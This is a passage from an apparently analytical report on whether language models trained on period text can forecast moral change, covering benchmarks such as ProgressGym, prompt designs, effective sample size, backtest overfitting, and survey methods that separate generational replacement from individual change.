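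| Task (scores out of 100) | Likelihood: talkie | Likelihood: modern twin | Own answer: talkie (chat) | Own answer: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 40 | 18 | 6 | 93 |
| Writing for a given period and setting | 25 | 14 | 33 | 71 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44 | 34 | 23 | 96 |

Talkie scored best overall of the seven models tested on likelihood, but modern commercial models were far better at writing answers. Even GPT-6 Astra tended to exaggerate, for instance by making nineteenth-century women too pious. The benchmark's developers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that can reflect on their own mistakes. Such chatbots might be useful in a history class, but they would not be suitable for a backtest.

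Talkie also does not answer consistently from one point in time. Its own answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average, so a tester should state the year in every prompt. The benchmark's developers point out that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, so even a perfect score would not mean a model represents the public.

### Nine centuries in ProgressGym

In ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues used language models to stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They started with Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, rather than training from scratch, and trained it further on text from one century at a time. This produced 18 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion for each century.

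The project sets three tasks for an algorithm that adjusts an AI system's values as the centuries pass:

- PG-Follow checks whether the system's values stay close to those of the current century.
- PG-Predict checks whether they are also close to those of later centuries.
- PG-Coevolve lets the influence run both ways. The model that stands in for people also learns from the AI system, so a system with outdated values can hold people back.

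Qiu and colleagues tested two families of algorithms. "Lifelong" algorithms train the system on the current century's preferences. "Extrapolative" algorithms first project those preferences forward. Suppose the seventeenth-century model prefers answer B to a question, coded −1, and the eighteenth-century model prefers answer A, coded +1. A straight line through the two points gives +3 for the nineteenth century, so the algorithm trains the system to prefer A more strongly. A more complicated version fits a curve to three centuries of preferences and projects it two centuries ahead.

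Each algorithm could start again from the original model every century or build on the previous century's version. It could also use either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to score answers, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the preferences without a second model. The table gives the better of the two starting points in each case.

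| Algorithm | Follow, RLHF (max. 8) | Follow, DPO (max. 8) | Predict, RLHF (max. 45) | Predict, DPO (max. 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

The highest score for prediction came from a lifelong algorithm, which does not try to predict change and so is equivalent to the no-change rule. Projecting the curve helped under RLHF, but still scored below every algorithm under DPO. On PG-Coevolve, projecting the curve scored 39.0 out of 45 with DPO, and a lifelong algorithm scored 38.6 with RLHF. Neither extrapolative algorithm could complete the task with RLHF. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They ran only the 8-billion-parameter models, and some of the training damaged a model so badly that it could no longer answer questions.

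A larger problem for a backtest is that Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text. Its "eighteenth-century" version therefore started with information about abolition and votes for women, and from later writing about both. Qiu and colleagues also used Mistral-7B, a modern model, to clean the old texts and put them into modern English, and GPT-4 to choose conversations for later training. Underwood and colleagues found that even after further training on period text, a modern model produced imitations that people could tell from the real thing.

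The shared starting point could also make the centuries look more alike than they were. The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to questions about moral foundations such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but nine versions of Llama 3 might give similar answers even if it had changed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. ProgressGym is useful for comparing algorithms, but a high score would therefore be weak evidence that an algorithm could have predicted moral change.

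### Would an idealizing prompt bring out later views?

Researchers can use an idealizing prompt to ask a model what people would conclude if they were fully informed and reflected carefully, rather than what they think now. Suppose a model with a 1930 cutoff defends school segregation when asked directly but rejects it under an idealizing prompt. That might mean the model can infer from the beliefs of 1930 what people would conclude on reflection. If so, a similar prompt might be worth trying on a modern model.

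No published study seems to have backtested predictions of moral or opinion change with a model trained only on period text. The closest is by Yakura and colleagues, who had talkie judge morally contested situations as good, bad or neither, but they used a plain prompt and were studying the people who talked to the model.

A test could ask the model in four ways about the same issue, such as whether the state should be allowed to sterilize people whom doctors consider unfit to have children.

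- **Plain prompt:** "Should the law allow this?"
- **Forecasting prompt:** "What will most people think of this in 1980?"
- **Idealizing prompt:** "What would people conclude about this if they knew all the facts and had reflected on it carefully and fairly?"
- **Placebo prompt:** "What would people say about this if they were writing a long letter to a serious newspaper?"

The placebo is needed because a few words can change the type of text a model produces. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes this in models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the models continued it as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced the antisemitic stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral opening for a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice. Similarly, words such as "reflected" and "fairly" might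 make a model imitate a reformer's essay. The placebo asks for serious writing but offers no extra information or reflection. If it changes the answers as much as the idealizing prompt does, the change probably comes from the style.

The likelihood method seems the best way to score the answers, because talkie does relatively well on it and it needs no modern judge. The tester writes two short answers in the language of the period, one for each side, and calculates

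score = *P*(later view) ÷ [*P*(later view) + *P*(opposing view)]

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and the later view is the one most people held in the year chosen for scoring. The tester should average the score over several wordings. Even this method needs caution because, according to *Chronologic*, no current model is accurate enough to be a firm basis for research on how such probabilities vary with context.

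A model may also be too weak to understand the idealizing prompt. Testers can check this with Yudkowsky's story about Fred and the diamond. They tell the model the story, including where the diamond is, and ask which box Fred would choose if he knew all the facts. If the model can't answer, testers can't conclude anything about reflection from its failure on moral questions.

Talkie can also be compared with its modern twin. If the idealizing prompt moves the twin's answers toward later views but not talkie's, a likely explanation is the twin's knowledge of later text. Ranke-4B allows a test without polls. If an idealizing prompt can predict moral change, it should bring the 1913 model's answers closer to the 1946 model's plain answers.

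### Choosing the issues and reading the results

The list must include issues on which the reformers of the time won and issues on which they lost. They won on school segregation and paid work for married women, and lost on compulsory sterilization and Prohibition. TypewriterLM is the better model for Prohibition because its text is supposed to end before the ban began. Abolishing the death penalty also counts as a loss if the tester scores against opinion around 1980, when most Americans supported the death penalty.

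The tester should also fix the scoring year in advance. A model that accepted same-sex relations under the idealizing prompt would disagree with most Americans in 1980 but agree with most in 2021.

The table shows five invented sets of results. Each figure is the average score, in percent, for the later view. On issues where reformers lost, the later view is the one they opposed.

| Invented result | Reformers | Plain | Placebo | Forecasting | Idealizing |
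|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Won | 30 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| | Lost | 50 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Effect of style | Won | 30 | 58 | 40 | 60 |
| | Lost | 50 | 29 | 45 | 27 |
| Siding with reformers | Won | 30 | 31 | 40 | 60 |
| | Lost | 50 | 49 | 45 | 27 |
| Forecast or leak | Won | 30 | 31 | 62 | 60 |
| | Lost | 50 | 49 | 72 | 70 |
| Match with later views | Won | 30 | 31 | 40 | 60 |
| | Lost | 50 | 49 | 53 | 70 |

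In four of the five cases, the idealizing prompt raises the score from 30 to 60 on issues where reformers won. A tester who used only those issues and only a plain and an idealizing prompt could not tell the four cases apart and might report them all as moral foresight.

If the placebo prompt has almost the same effect as the idealizing prompt, the model is probably responding to the request for serious writing. If only the idealizing prompt has an effect, but it also moves the model toward supporting compulsory sterilization and Prohibition, the model associates reflection with reform, which would explain both its correct prediction about segregation and its wrong one about eugenics.

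If the forecasting prompt works just as well, the idealizing prompt adds nothing. The model may have predicted the change from trends in its training text, or material from after the cutoff may have leaked into that text. To check for leaks, the tester should search the training text for later discussions of each issue and ask the model what happened to the relevant laws after the cutoff.

The most interesting result would be the last one, in which the idealizing prompt moves the model toward the view that later prevailed, whether reformers won or lost, while the placebo has no effect and the forecasting prompt has a much smaller one. The tester should repeat the test on the base model to check that the effect does not come from an AI judge. If the effect remained, it would be evidence that the prompt helps pick out views that later prevailed.

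Eugenics is probably the hardest issue for the model to get right. Because supporters of eugenics claimed to be applying science, asking the model to imagine that people "knew all the facts" could easily make it favour eugenics more. Rejecting compulsory sterilization under the idealizing prompt, after accepting it under the plain one, would be more impressive than rejecting segregation.

### The dissenters were already in print

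Even the best result would be hard to interpret, because most moral views that later prevailed had supporters long before, and their writing is part of the training text. The Crooked Timber blog post *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* (2023) gives the example of slavery. The theologian Jonathan Edwards defended it in the eighteenth century only because other people had condemned it, and enslavers who signed the Declaration of Independence were condemned by their own words. A model trained on text from that period could reject slavery by repeating what some people already said.

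A correct prediction would still have some value if the model drew it from dissent in its training text. Human reformers also build on earlier dissent, and a method that picked out the right minority view would help anyone looking for today's counterpart to slavery. But every period has many minority views, and most never become widely accepted, so the test has to show that the model can tell which ones will.

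To check this, the tester can estimate how common each minority view was in the training text and compare views that were about equally common. Suppose two views each appear in 10 percent of the passages on their subject, and only one of them later prevailed. If the idealizing prompt raises the model's support for both to 40 percent, it has merely favoured dissent. If it raises support for the winner to 40 percent and leaves the loser at 12, the model has distinguished between them. With enough issues, the tester could estimate

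rise in support = *a* + *b* × share of period text + *c* × later success + error

where later success is 1 if the view prevailed and 0 if it did not. A positive *c* would mean that the prompt favours future winners beyond what their presence in the text explains. TypewriterLM suits this check because Luo and colleagues are releasing its training text along with the model. Somebody would still have to read or classify the passages. The word-embedding method of Xie and colleagues can't replace that work, because it doesn't count how many writers held each view.

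Surviving text may favour people whose views later prevailed, because what people keep depends on what they later care about. Evans calls this "a shadow of the future on past data". Libraries had more reason to preserve and scan the writings of abolitionists than those of forgotten cranks. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning that models trained on period text inherit the biases of archives and of choices about what to digitise. A model could therefore learn that some dissenters mattered more than others even if every document in its training text were correctly dated.

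This bias would make the method look better in a backtest than it would be today. Nobody yet knows which moral minorities of the 2020s will win, so the writing of this decade has not been selected in their favor, and a modern model would not have that help. Newspapers may partly solve the problem, since libraries often preserved and scanned complete runs. The tester could count the dissenters in them and check whether the eventual winners were as prominent as the book collections suggest.

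Any such count would also miss dissent that hardly reached print. Enslaved people, for example, expressed their dissent in revolts, as Crooked Timber notes.

The strongest evidence would come from a model predicting a later view that nobody had expressed in its training text, because it could not be repeating a dissenter. Qiu and colleagues consider the emergence of new moral concepts a basic problem for methods that learn from historical data, since extending an existing trend is much easier than producing an idea missing from the record. A tester could search for such cases, but proving that a view was absent from the text would be hard, and a model that recalls only a third of the major events before its cutoff is unlikely to produce a new view.

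## Counting independent episodes and judging statistical significance

The 16 survey questions in Ghenis's longest test provide less evidence than 16 independent predictions would. When a country becomes more liberal in general, opinion moves the same way on many questions at once, so a forecaster who expected this gets most of them right together.

### Why 16 questions can amount to three

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated cases at hand. Suppose a tester scores *n* forecasts, each score has variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, success on one question makes success on another no more likely. If ρ is 1, the forecaster gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The average score then has

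variance = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The term (*n* − 1)ρ appears because each score is correlated with *n* − 1 others. The average of *n*_eff independent scores would have a variance of σ²/*n*_eff. Setting the two equal gives

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With 16 questions and an average correlation of 0.3, this is 16/5.5, or about 2.9.

Adding questions soon does little to increase the effective sample size, which can't exceed 1/ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes this limit when applying the formula to repeated answers from AI models.

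| Average correlation | 16 questions | 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

### Estimating the correlation

The figure of 0.3 is an assumed correlation between a forecaster's successes on different questions. A tester can't get the true value directly from the survey's correlations between individuals' answers, such as the tendency of people who accept premarital sex to accept same-sex relations too.

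One way to estimate ρ, the average correlation between a forecaster's results on different questions, is to repeat the test over several separate periods. If a forecaster gets 80 percent right on average and the 16 questions are independent, the share correct should vary between periods with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points instead, the variance is four times what independence would produce, so 1 + 15ρ = 4 and ρ = 0.2. The effective sample size is then 16/4, or 4. But the GSS covers only about 50 years, enough for five separate ten-year periods. With five results, the 95 percent range for the effective sample size would run from about 1 to 11.

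The same comparison of variances works much better where data are plentiful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied it to AI models that rated each item ten times. The correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A tester who asks one model for the same forecast ten times should therefore not count the answers as ten independent forecasts.

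### Judging small scores

If five cases are independent, forecasts made by coin flip would all be correct with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold that researchers commonly use for statistical significance. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the time a single coin flip decides whether all five forecasts are correct, and that otherwise each forecast has its own flip. This gives a correlation of 0.3, and the probability of five correct forecasts rises to 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/32, or about 17 percent.

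Replacing 5 with the effective sample size of 2.3 changes the answer slightly, to 21 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the formula corrects a variance, so using it to calculate the probability of a particular score gives only a rough approximation.

A coin is also the wrong baseline when most opinions move in one direction. In Ghenis's test, the model got the direction right on 14 of 16 questions, and always predicting "more liberal" would have got 13. A coin would get 14 or more right with probability 0.002. For a forecaster with a 13/16 chance on each question, the probability is

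120(13/16)¹⁴(3/16)² + 16(13/16)¹⁵(3/16) + (13/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.40

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly 14, 15 and 16 questions right. So a forecaster no better than the simple rule would match or beat the model's score 40 percent of the time, even if they were independent questions.

The tester can also look only at the questions where the model and the rule differed. The model alone was right on two, and the rule alone was right on one. If each of these three questions were decided by a fair coin flip, the model would do at least this well half the time. Direct comparisons like this are usually more precise than comparing two separate averages, because forecasters tend to find the same questions hard. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasting, relies on this advantage, but its developers acknowledge that correlated questions could still make their results look too certain.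 They think covering many subjects reduces this problem somewhat, but a tester who uses only one country's moral opinions doesn't have that variety.

### How many episodes are enough?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating in advance how small a difference a test could detect, to decide whether the test is worth running. Suppose a simple rule is right 65 percent of the time and a forecaster is right 80 percent of the time. The tester wants at most a 5 percent chance of crediting a forecaster who is no better than the rule, and an 80 percent chance of recognising the better one. The number of independent episodes needed is about

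*n* = [(1.645√(0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842√(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 56

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for a one-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The forecaster would need at least 43 correct predictions out of 56 to pass. With only 16 independent episodes, the pass mark would be 14, and a forecaster whose true accuracy was 80 percent would reach it only 35 percent of the time.

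This treats the rule's 65 percent as exact. If the tester has to measure both forecasters on the same episodes, the number of episodes needed ranges from about 40, if the better forecaster is right whenever the other is, to about 110, if their successes are unrelated.

Survey questions from one country and period are very unlikely to provide 56 independent episodes. If the average correlation between the questions is above 1/56, or about 0.018, no number of questions would be enough.

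### What counts as one episode

An episode is one historical shift in moral opinion, and it counts as independent only if its causes are largely separate from those of the others. By this standard, women's suffrage in 40 countries does not count as 40 independent episodes. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, traced how women gained equal voting rights in 177 countries. In 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the change. In 44 percent, women gained the vote after some men already had it. The remaining countries either enfranchised everyone at once or did so after an interruption such as a dictatorship.

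The dates of women's suffrage also cluster by region. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, most countries gave women the vote as they gained independence. Since 1950, every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. Someone in 1955 who predicted women's suffrage in 20 future states could have got all 20 right by noticing that one norm.

Later cases seem to be less independent than earlier ones. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, a study of 133 countries from 1890 to 1990, found that national politics mattered less over time and international influences more. Paxton, Hughes and Green, in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, also found that growing international pressure helped explain when women gained political rights. This is Galton's problem again. Counting each regional wave once would leave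 about seven cases worldwide.

The number of independent episodes depends partly on what the forecaster has to predict. Whether women would eventually get the vote is close to a single question, but forecasts of when they would get it provide more separate tests, because the dates varied for local reasons. Switzerland, for example, gave men a lasting right to vote in 1848, before any other country, but gave it to women only in 1971. However, Teele argues that, where some men could already vote, the timing depended heavily on whether politicians facing close elections expected women to support them. If so, a forecaster could predict the timing well without understanding moral opinion.

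Gay rights and premarital sex in the United States are harder to classify as one episode or two. Baldassarri and Park found that Americans became more liberal on all of 37 moral issues except extramarital sex, which suggests that the issues share causes. Ghenis's figures also suggest this, since acceptance of both same-sex relations and premarital sex fell between 2022 and 2024. But support for same-sex marriage rose by 47 points between 1988 and 2016, about twice the rise in acceptance of premarital sex over a similar period. The two issues are therefore close to one episode if the tester scores only the direction of change, and somewhat more than one if the tester scores how far opinion moved.

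Party politics can also link questions that seem unrelated. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) built 66 series of American opinion on different policies. On 20 of 21 strongly partisan subjects, opinion tended to move away from the position of the president's party. On health policy, it moved by about half a point a year. At least six of Ghenis's 16 questions concern these partisan subjects, including health spending, abortion, gun permits and school prayer, so the same change of president could affect them all.

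Opinion on equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people followed a different pattern, becoming more liberal over the long term whichever party held the presidency. Coggins and colleagues attribute these trends to social movements, changing norms and major events that affected each group in its own way. These separate causes are a reason to count three episodes, although the movements learned from one another. Reasonable people will group such cases differently, so a tester should publish the grouping before the test and report the result under both a generous and a strict count.

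### A short list of moral revolutions

Looking further back in history adds fewer cases than one might expect. Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) examines three completed moral revolutions: the end of duelling in Britain, the end of footbinding in China, and the abolition of slavery in the British Empire. It also discusses honour killing, which has yet to end. Two of the three completed cases come from the same country in the same century.

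Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues searched two decades of philosophical writing for *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022) and based their review mainly on seven authors. The list of cases comes to about ten with the others they mention, such as the nineteenth-century campaign for women's rights in the United States and the recognition that animals matter morally.

Philosophers also disagree about which changes count as moral revolutions. Robert Baker counts a change only if dissidents set out to bring it about, and calls unplanned change "drift". Klenk and colleagues read Appiah as not presenting the end of duelling or footbinding as planned, so Baker's definition might exclude both. Klenk and colleagues add that the examples are probably a biased selection, since most are changes that the authors approve of.

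Even a perfect score on ten independent cases would not be significant against a rule that is right 13 times in 16, because the rule would get all ten right 12.5 percent of the time. A forecaster would need 15 correct in a row before the rule's chance of doing the same fell below 5 percent.

### Trying many versions

These calculations assume that the tester ran one test. A tester might instead try four prompts on five models with three cutoffs, for 60 versions in all, and report the best. If every version were only guessing and their guesses were independent, the best would get at least 12 of 16 questions right with probability 0.9, and at least 13 right almost half the time.

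Choosing the version that best fits past results, including their accidents, is called backtest overfitting. The problem is familiar in finance, where Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, studied it using the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's extra return over a safe asset by its variability. If a researcher tries ten worthless strategies on a year of data, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57, although the true value for all ten is zero. With five years of data, trying more than 45 independent strategies almost guarantees finding a worthless one with a ratio of 1.

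The usual protection is to keep some data for a final check. But in their companion paper, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), the same researchers object that this check ignores how many versions the researcher tried, and that experienced analysts already know roughly what happened in the data they set aside. Anyone who designs a prompt about same-sex marriage today also knows roughly what happened.

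Their alternative uses the results of every version. The researcher divides the record into, for example, 16 blocks of time, picks the version that does best on eight of them, and sees how it ranks on the other eight. The researcher repeats this for all of the nearly 13,000 ways to split the blocks in half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median version on the eight blocks not used to choose it.

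Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the method by testing 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, but the probability of overfitting was 55 percent. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, that probability fell to 13 percent.

A tester of moral forecasts could do the same with episodes in place of blocks, though eight episodes would allow only 70 ways to split them in half. The tester would have to include every version they tried, because leaving out failures makes overfitting look less likely. The method also can't detect look-ahead bias, because a model that has memorized the outcomes will do well on both halves of every split.

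### Remedies and their costs

Pre-registration limits how many versions of the test can be tried. Before running the test, the tester publishes the questions, grouping, cutoffs, models, prompts, baselines and pass mark. The drawback is that the tester can't quietly fix a bad prompt and has to label any later version as exploratory.

The tester can get more realistic error ranges by resampling whole episodes. They draw episodes at random, with repeats allowed, keep all the questions within each one together, and recalculate the score, repeating the process many times. The spread of those scores shows how much the result depends on which episodes happened to be in the test. The ranges will usually be wider than those from resampling single questions, but they are unreliable when there are few episodes. For example, if a forecaster got everything right in five episodes, every resample would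 also score 100 percent, wrongly suggesting that there was no uncertainty.

Finding more episodes would help most. Many small local shifts, such as changes in opinion on particular issues in individual towns or states, can provide more separate cases than a few national revolutions. The tester should subtract the national trend and ask the forecaster which places will change more than the rest, since otherwise opinion in different places will rise and fall together. But small shifts require large surveys to measure. With 400 respondents in each of two surveys, the standard error of a change is about 3.5 points when opinion is evenly divided. Reducing it to 1 point takes 5,000 respondents per survey. Success in predicting small shifts would also be weaker evidence that the forecaster could predict a change as large as the abolition of slavery.

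Registering forecasts now and scoring them later also stops the tester from choosing the best version once the outcome is known, provided the forecaster publishes only one. In finance, Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later, but moral forecasts take much longer to score.

The 102 opinions that Strimling and colleagues forecast for 2020 to 2030 all concern one country in one decade, so the forecasts will not be independent even after the results are in. If their average correlation is 0.1, they would be equivalent to about nine independent cases. Reaching 56 would take similar forecasts for other countries and later decades.

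## Finding out whether reflection caused the change

Even if a forecaster succeeded on 56 independent episodes, that would not show that people had reasoned their way to their new opinions. Using such forecasts to estimate idealized endorsement also requires that actual change tracks reflection. To check this, a tester has to estimate for each episode how much of the change came from people learning relevant facts, hearing from those affected or thinking harder.

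### Changes that need no better reasoning

Cohort replacement can change a country's average opinion without anybody changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Differences between generations were larger than changes within them for 195 (69 percent) of Hout's 283 GSS measures.

Personal contact can change someone's view without giving them a new argument. For example, a man who finds out that his brother is gay may stop condemning gay people. But the contact may also have taught him something true about gay people's lives.

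Laws can change what people think others believe. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the June 2015 ruling. After the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes stayed the same. The change in perceptions lasted at least some weeks, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

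In an experiment before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck told some of 1,673 participants that experts expected the court to decide in favour of same-sex marriage, and told others the opposite. Those who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support and also became more supportive. So it is unclear how far a ruling changes private opinion. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a study in which bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own laws, though those states may differ in other ways.

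A change in perceived norms can also lead people to stop hiding a view they already held. The economist Timur Kuran called this hiding "preference falsification" and used it to explain why the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. A survey taken as people stop hiding their views would record a rapid change of opinion even if no one's private opinion had changed. Conversely, opponents of a newly popular view can start hiding theirs.

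Many people take their opinions from their party. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell sharply after 2021, while Democratic support stayed high. A strong new argument would probably have moved some Democrats too, so party cues seem to explain the drop better, though the polls can't prove it.

Material conditions also matter. Besides the general effect of rising wealth, a change in costs or technology can make an old rule harder to keep. *Global directions of change in moral norms* gives the example of unmarried couples living together in Stockholm in the 1800s, which a historian has attributed to the rising cost of getting married.

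Finally, wars and political shocks can move opinion quickly. Britain gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918, near the end of the First World War, after suffragists had failed for decades to win it in Parliament. Historians still disagree about how much the war mattered. In the United States, opinion on free speech for people who advocate military rule typically moved by about 11 points per question between 2018 and 2021, compared with about 4 points on questions about homosexuality. Strimling and colleagues link the larger shift to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, although the survey's move online may explain part of it.

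### Splitting a trend by generation

Of these causes, cohort replacement is the easiest to measure. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a way to separate it from individual change, using ordinary repeated surveys. The researcher fits

opinion = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year + error

Here *b*₁ is how much opinion changes per year among people born at the same time, and *b*₂ is how much it differs per year of birth among people interviewed at the same time. The two parts of the trend are

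individual change = *b*₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)

cohort replacement = *b*₂ × (average birth year in last survey − average birth year in first survey)

Suppose support for some policy rose from 30 percent in 1990 to 52 percent in 2010, and the average respondent was born in 1945 in the first survey and in 1963 in the last. If *b*₁ is 0.65 points and *b*₂ is 0.5 points, individual change contributes 0.65 × 20 = 13 points and cohort replacement contributes 0.5 × 18 = 9. Together they account for the whole rise of 22 points. About 40 percent of the rise came from cohort replacement, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

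The two parts add up to the observed change only if opinion moves in roughly straight lines across years and generations. Hout warns that theory predicts curves instead, and that researchers should use a linear model "with caution, if at all". So Hout estimated a separate effect for each survey year and each group of birth years, then measured how much survey year improved predictions of people's answers once birth group was known, and vice versa. The table shows the results for some of the measures that changed most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

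| Measure | Added by survey year | Added by birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Morality of same-sex relations | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Legalizing marijuana | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Morality of premarital sex | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Free speech and other liberties for atheists | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the press | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Americans' views of premarital sex changed mostly because younger generations replaced older ones, while their confidence in the press changed within generations. Their views of same-sex marriage changed about equally in both ways.

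Neither method can fully separate ageing from the other two influences, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. If people grow more conservative as they age, that shows up in the equation as individual change over time. Hout looked for signs of ageing in how generations diverged from one survey to the next and found significant signs in only 25 of the 283 measures, including retirement and marriage.

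Splitting a trend into cohort replacement and adults changing their minds also doesn't show who was reasoning. A generation may hold a new view because its members heard better arguments at 16, and adults may change their minds because their friends did. But the split does narrow the search for causes. If most of a trend is cohort replacement, the causes lie in how young people formed their views, perhaps decades before the average moved.

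### Do adults change their minds for good?

Most GSS rounds interview new people, so they can't show whether a given adult adopted a new view and kept it. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. They used three GSS panels conducted between 2006 and 2014, each of which interviewed the same people three times over four years.

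They compared two accounts of why people give different answers at different times. On the "active updating" account, people who change their answer keep the new one until something else moves them. Their latest answer is then the best guide to their next. On the "settled dispositions" account, people have a fixed tendency and their answers wander around it, so an answer from four years ago is as good a guide as one from two years ago. The model that combines the two is

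third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer] + error

If dispositions are settled, *φ* should be 0.5, which gives both earlier answers equal weight. Lasting change pushes *φ* toward 1. The value of *β* shows how consistent people's answers are overall.

For 75 of the measures, about 40 percent, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change, and most estimates of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6. Their example is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey count only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. (If people with a real change of view always repeat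 the new answer and the others do so half the time, the number is 37, or 1.6 percent.)

There were some clear exceptions:

- All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey connect this to the prominence of the issue and to leaders of both parties, including President Obama, coming out in favour of same-sex marriage.
- On 14 measures, lasting change was more common among younger adults. On some, such as whether people can be trusted, it disappeared after 30. Another eight measures showed the reverse pattern.
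- Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church, tended to last. So did changes of party, while changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves mostly didn't.
- Answers changed lastingly when the thing in question had changed. For confidence in the executive branch, *φ* was 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the next one.

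These results count against the view that moral change comes from adults thinking things over. Even the exceptions are ambiguous, because Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting change as updating, whatever caused it. Adults who changed their views on gay rights, for example, may have been weighing arguments or following their leaders.

But if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the method misses the change, because it appears in the constant *α* and not in *φ*. Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting change on marijuana and inferred that support for legalization grew mainly through cohort replacement. Yet support rose from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2018, and people who reached adulthood in those years made up only about a seventh of adults by 2018. Even if all of them had favoured legalization and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have risen by only about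 11 points, so many adults must have changed their answers.

Random errors in people's answers also push *φ* toward 0.5, which hides some real change. Four years is a short time, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes do change after major life transitions.

Rosenfeld estimates that the average GSS attitude moves by only about 0.7 points in two years, so even rare changes of mind can produce an average trend. It is enough for 1 percent of people to lastingly change their minds every two years, if nearly all of them move in the same direction. The important question is then why the changes run mostly in one direction.

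### The case for arguments

Moral argument theory, which Strimling and colleagues used for their forecasts, offers an answer. *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, a 2019 article by Strimling, Vartanova, Jansson and Eriksson, was its largest early test. It covered 74 moral issues in American surveys from 1972 to 2016, as Nautilus reported. The researchers compared how strongly each position and its opposite were connected to arguments about harm and fairness. Opinion moved faster toward positions with a larger advantage in these connections, among both liberals and conservatives.

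In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling gives the example of same-sex marriage, where the arguments in favor appeal to fairness and those against appeal to authority and purity. On euthanasia, both sides have strong arguments, so opinion has moved more slowly.

To measure a position's argument advantage, researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". In the version used for the American forecasts, participants tick the arguments that could justify their own position and, separately, those that people on the other side would use. This version counts only arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Suppose 50, 70 and 60 percent of participants tick three such arguments for a position, and 10, 20 and 30 percent tick them against it. The differences are 40, 50 and 30 points, which average 40,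 so the position has an argument advantage of 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings depend little on who gives them. *Global directions of change in moral norms* found almost perfect agreement between Greek and American participants (0.96, where 1 is complete agreement), and people who disagree about an issue still mostly agree on which arguments fit which side.

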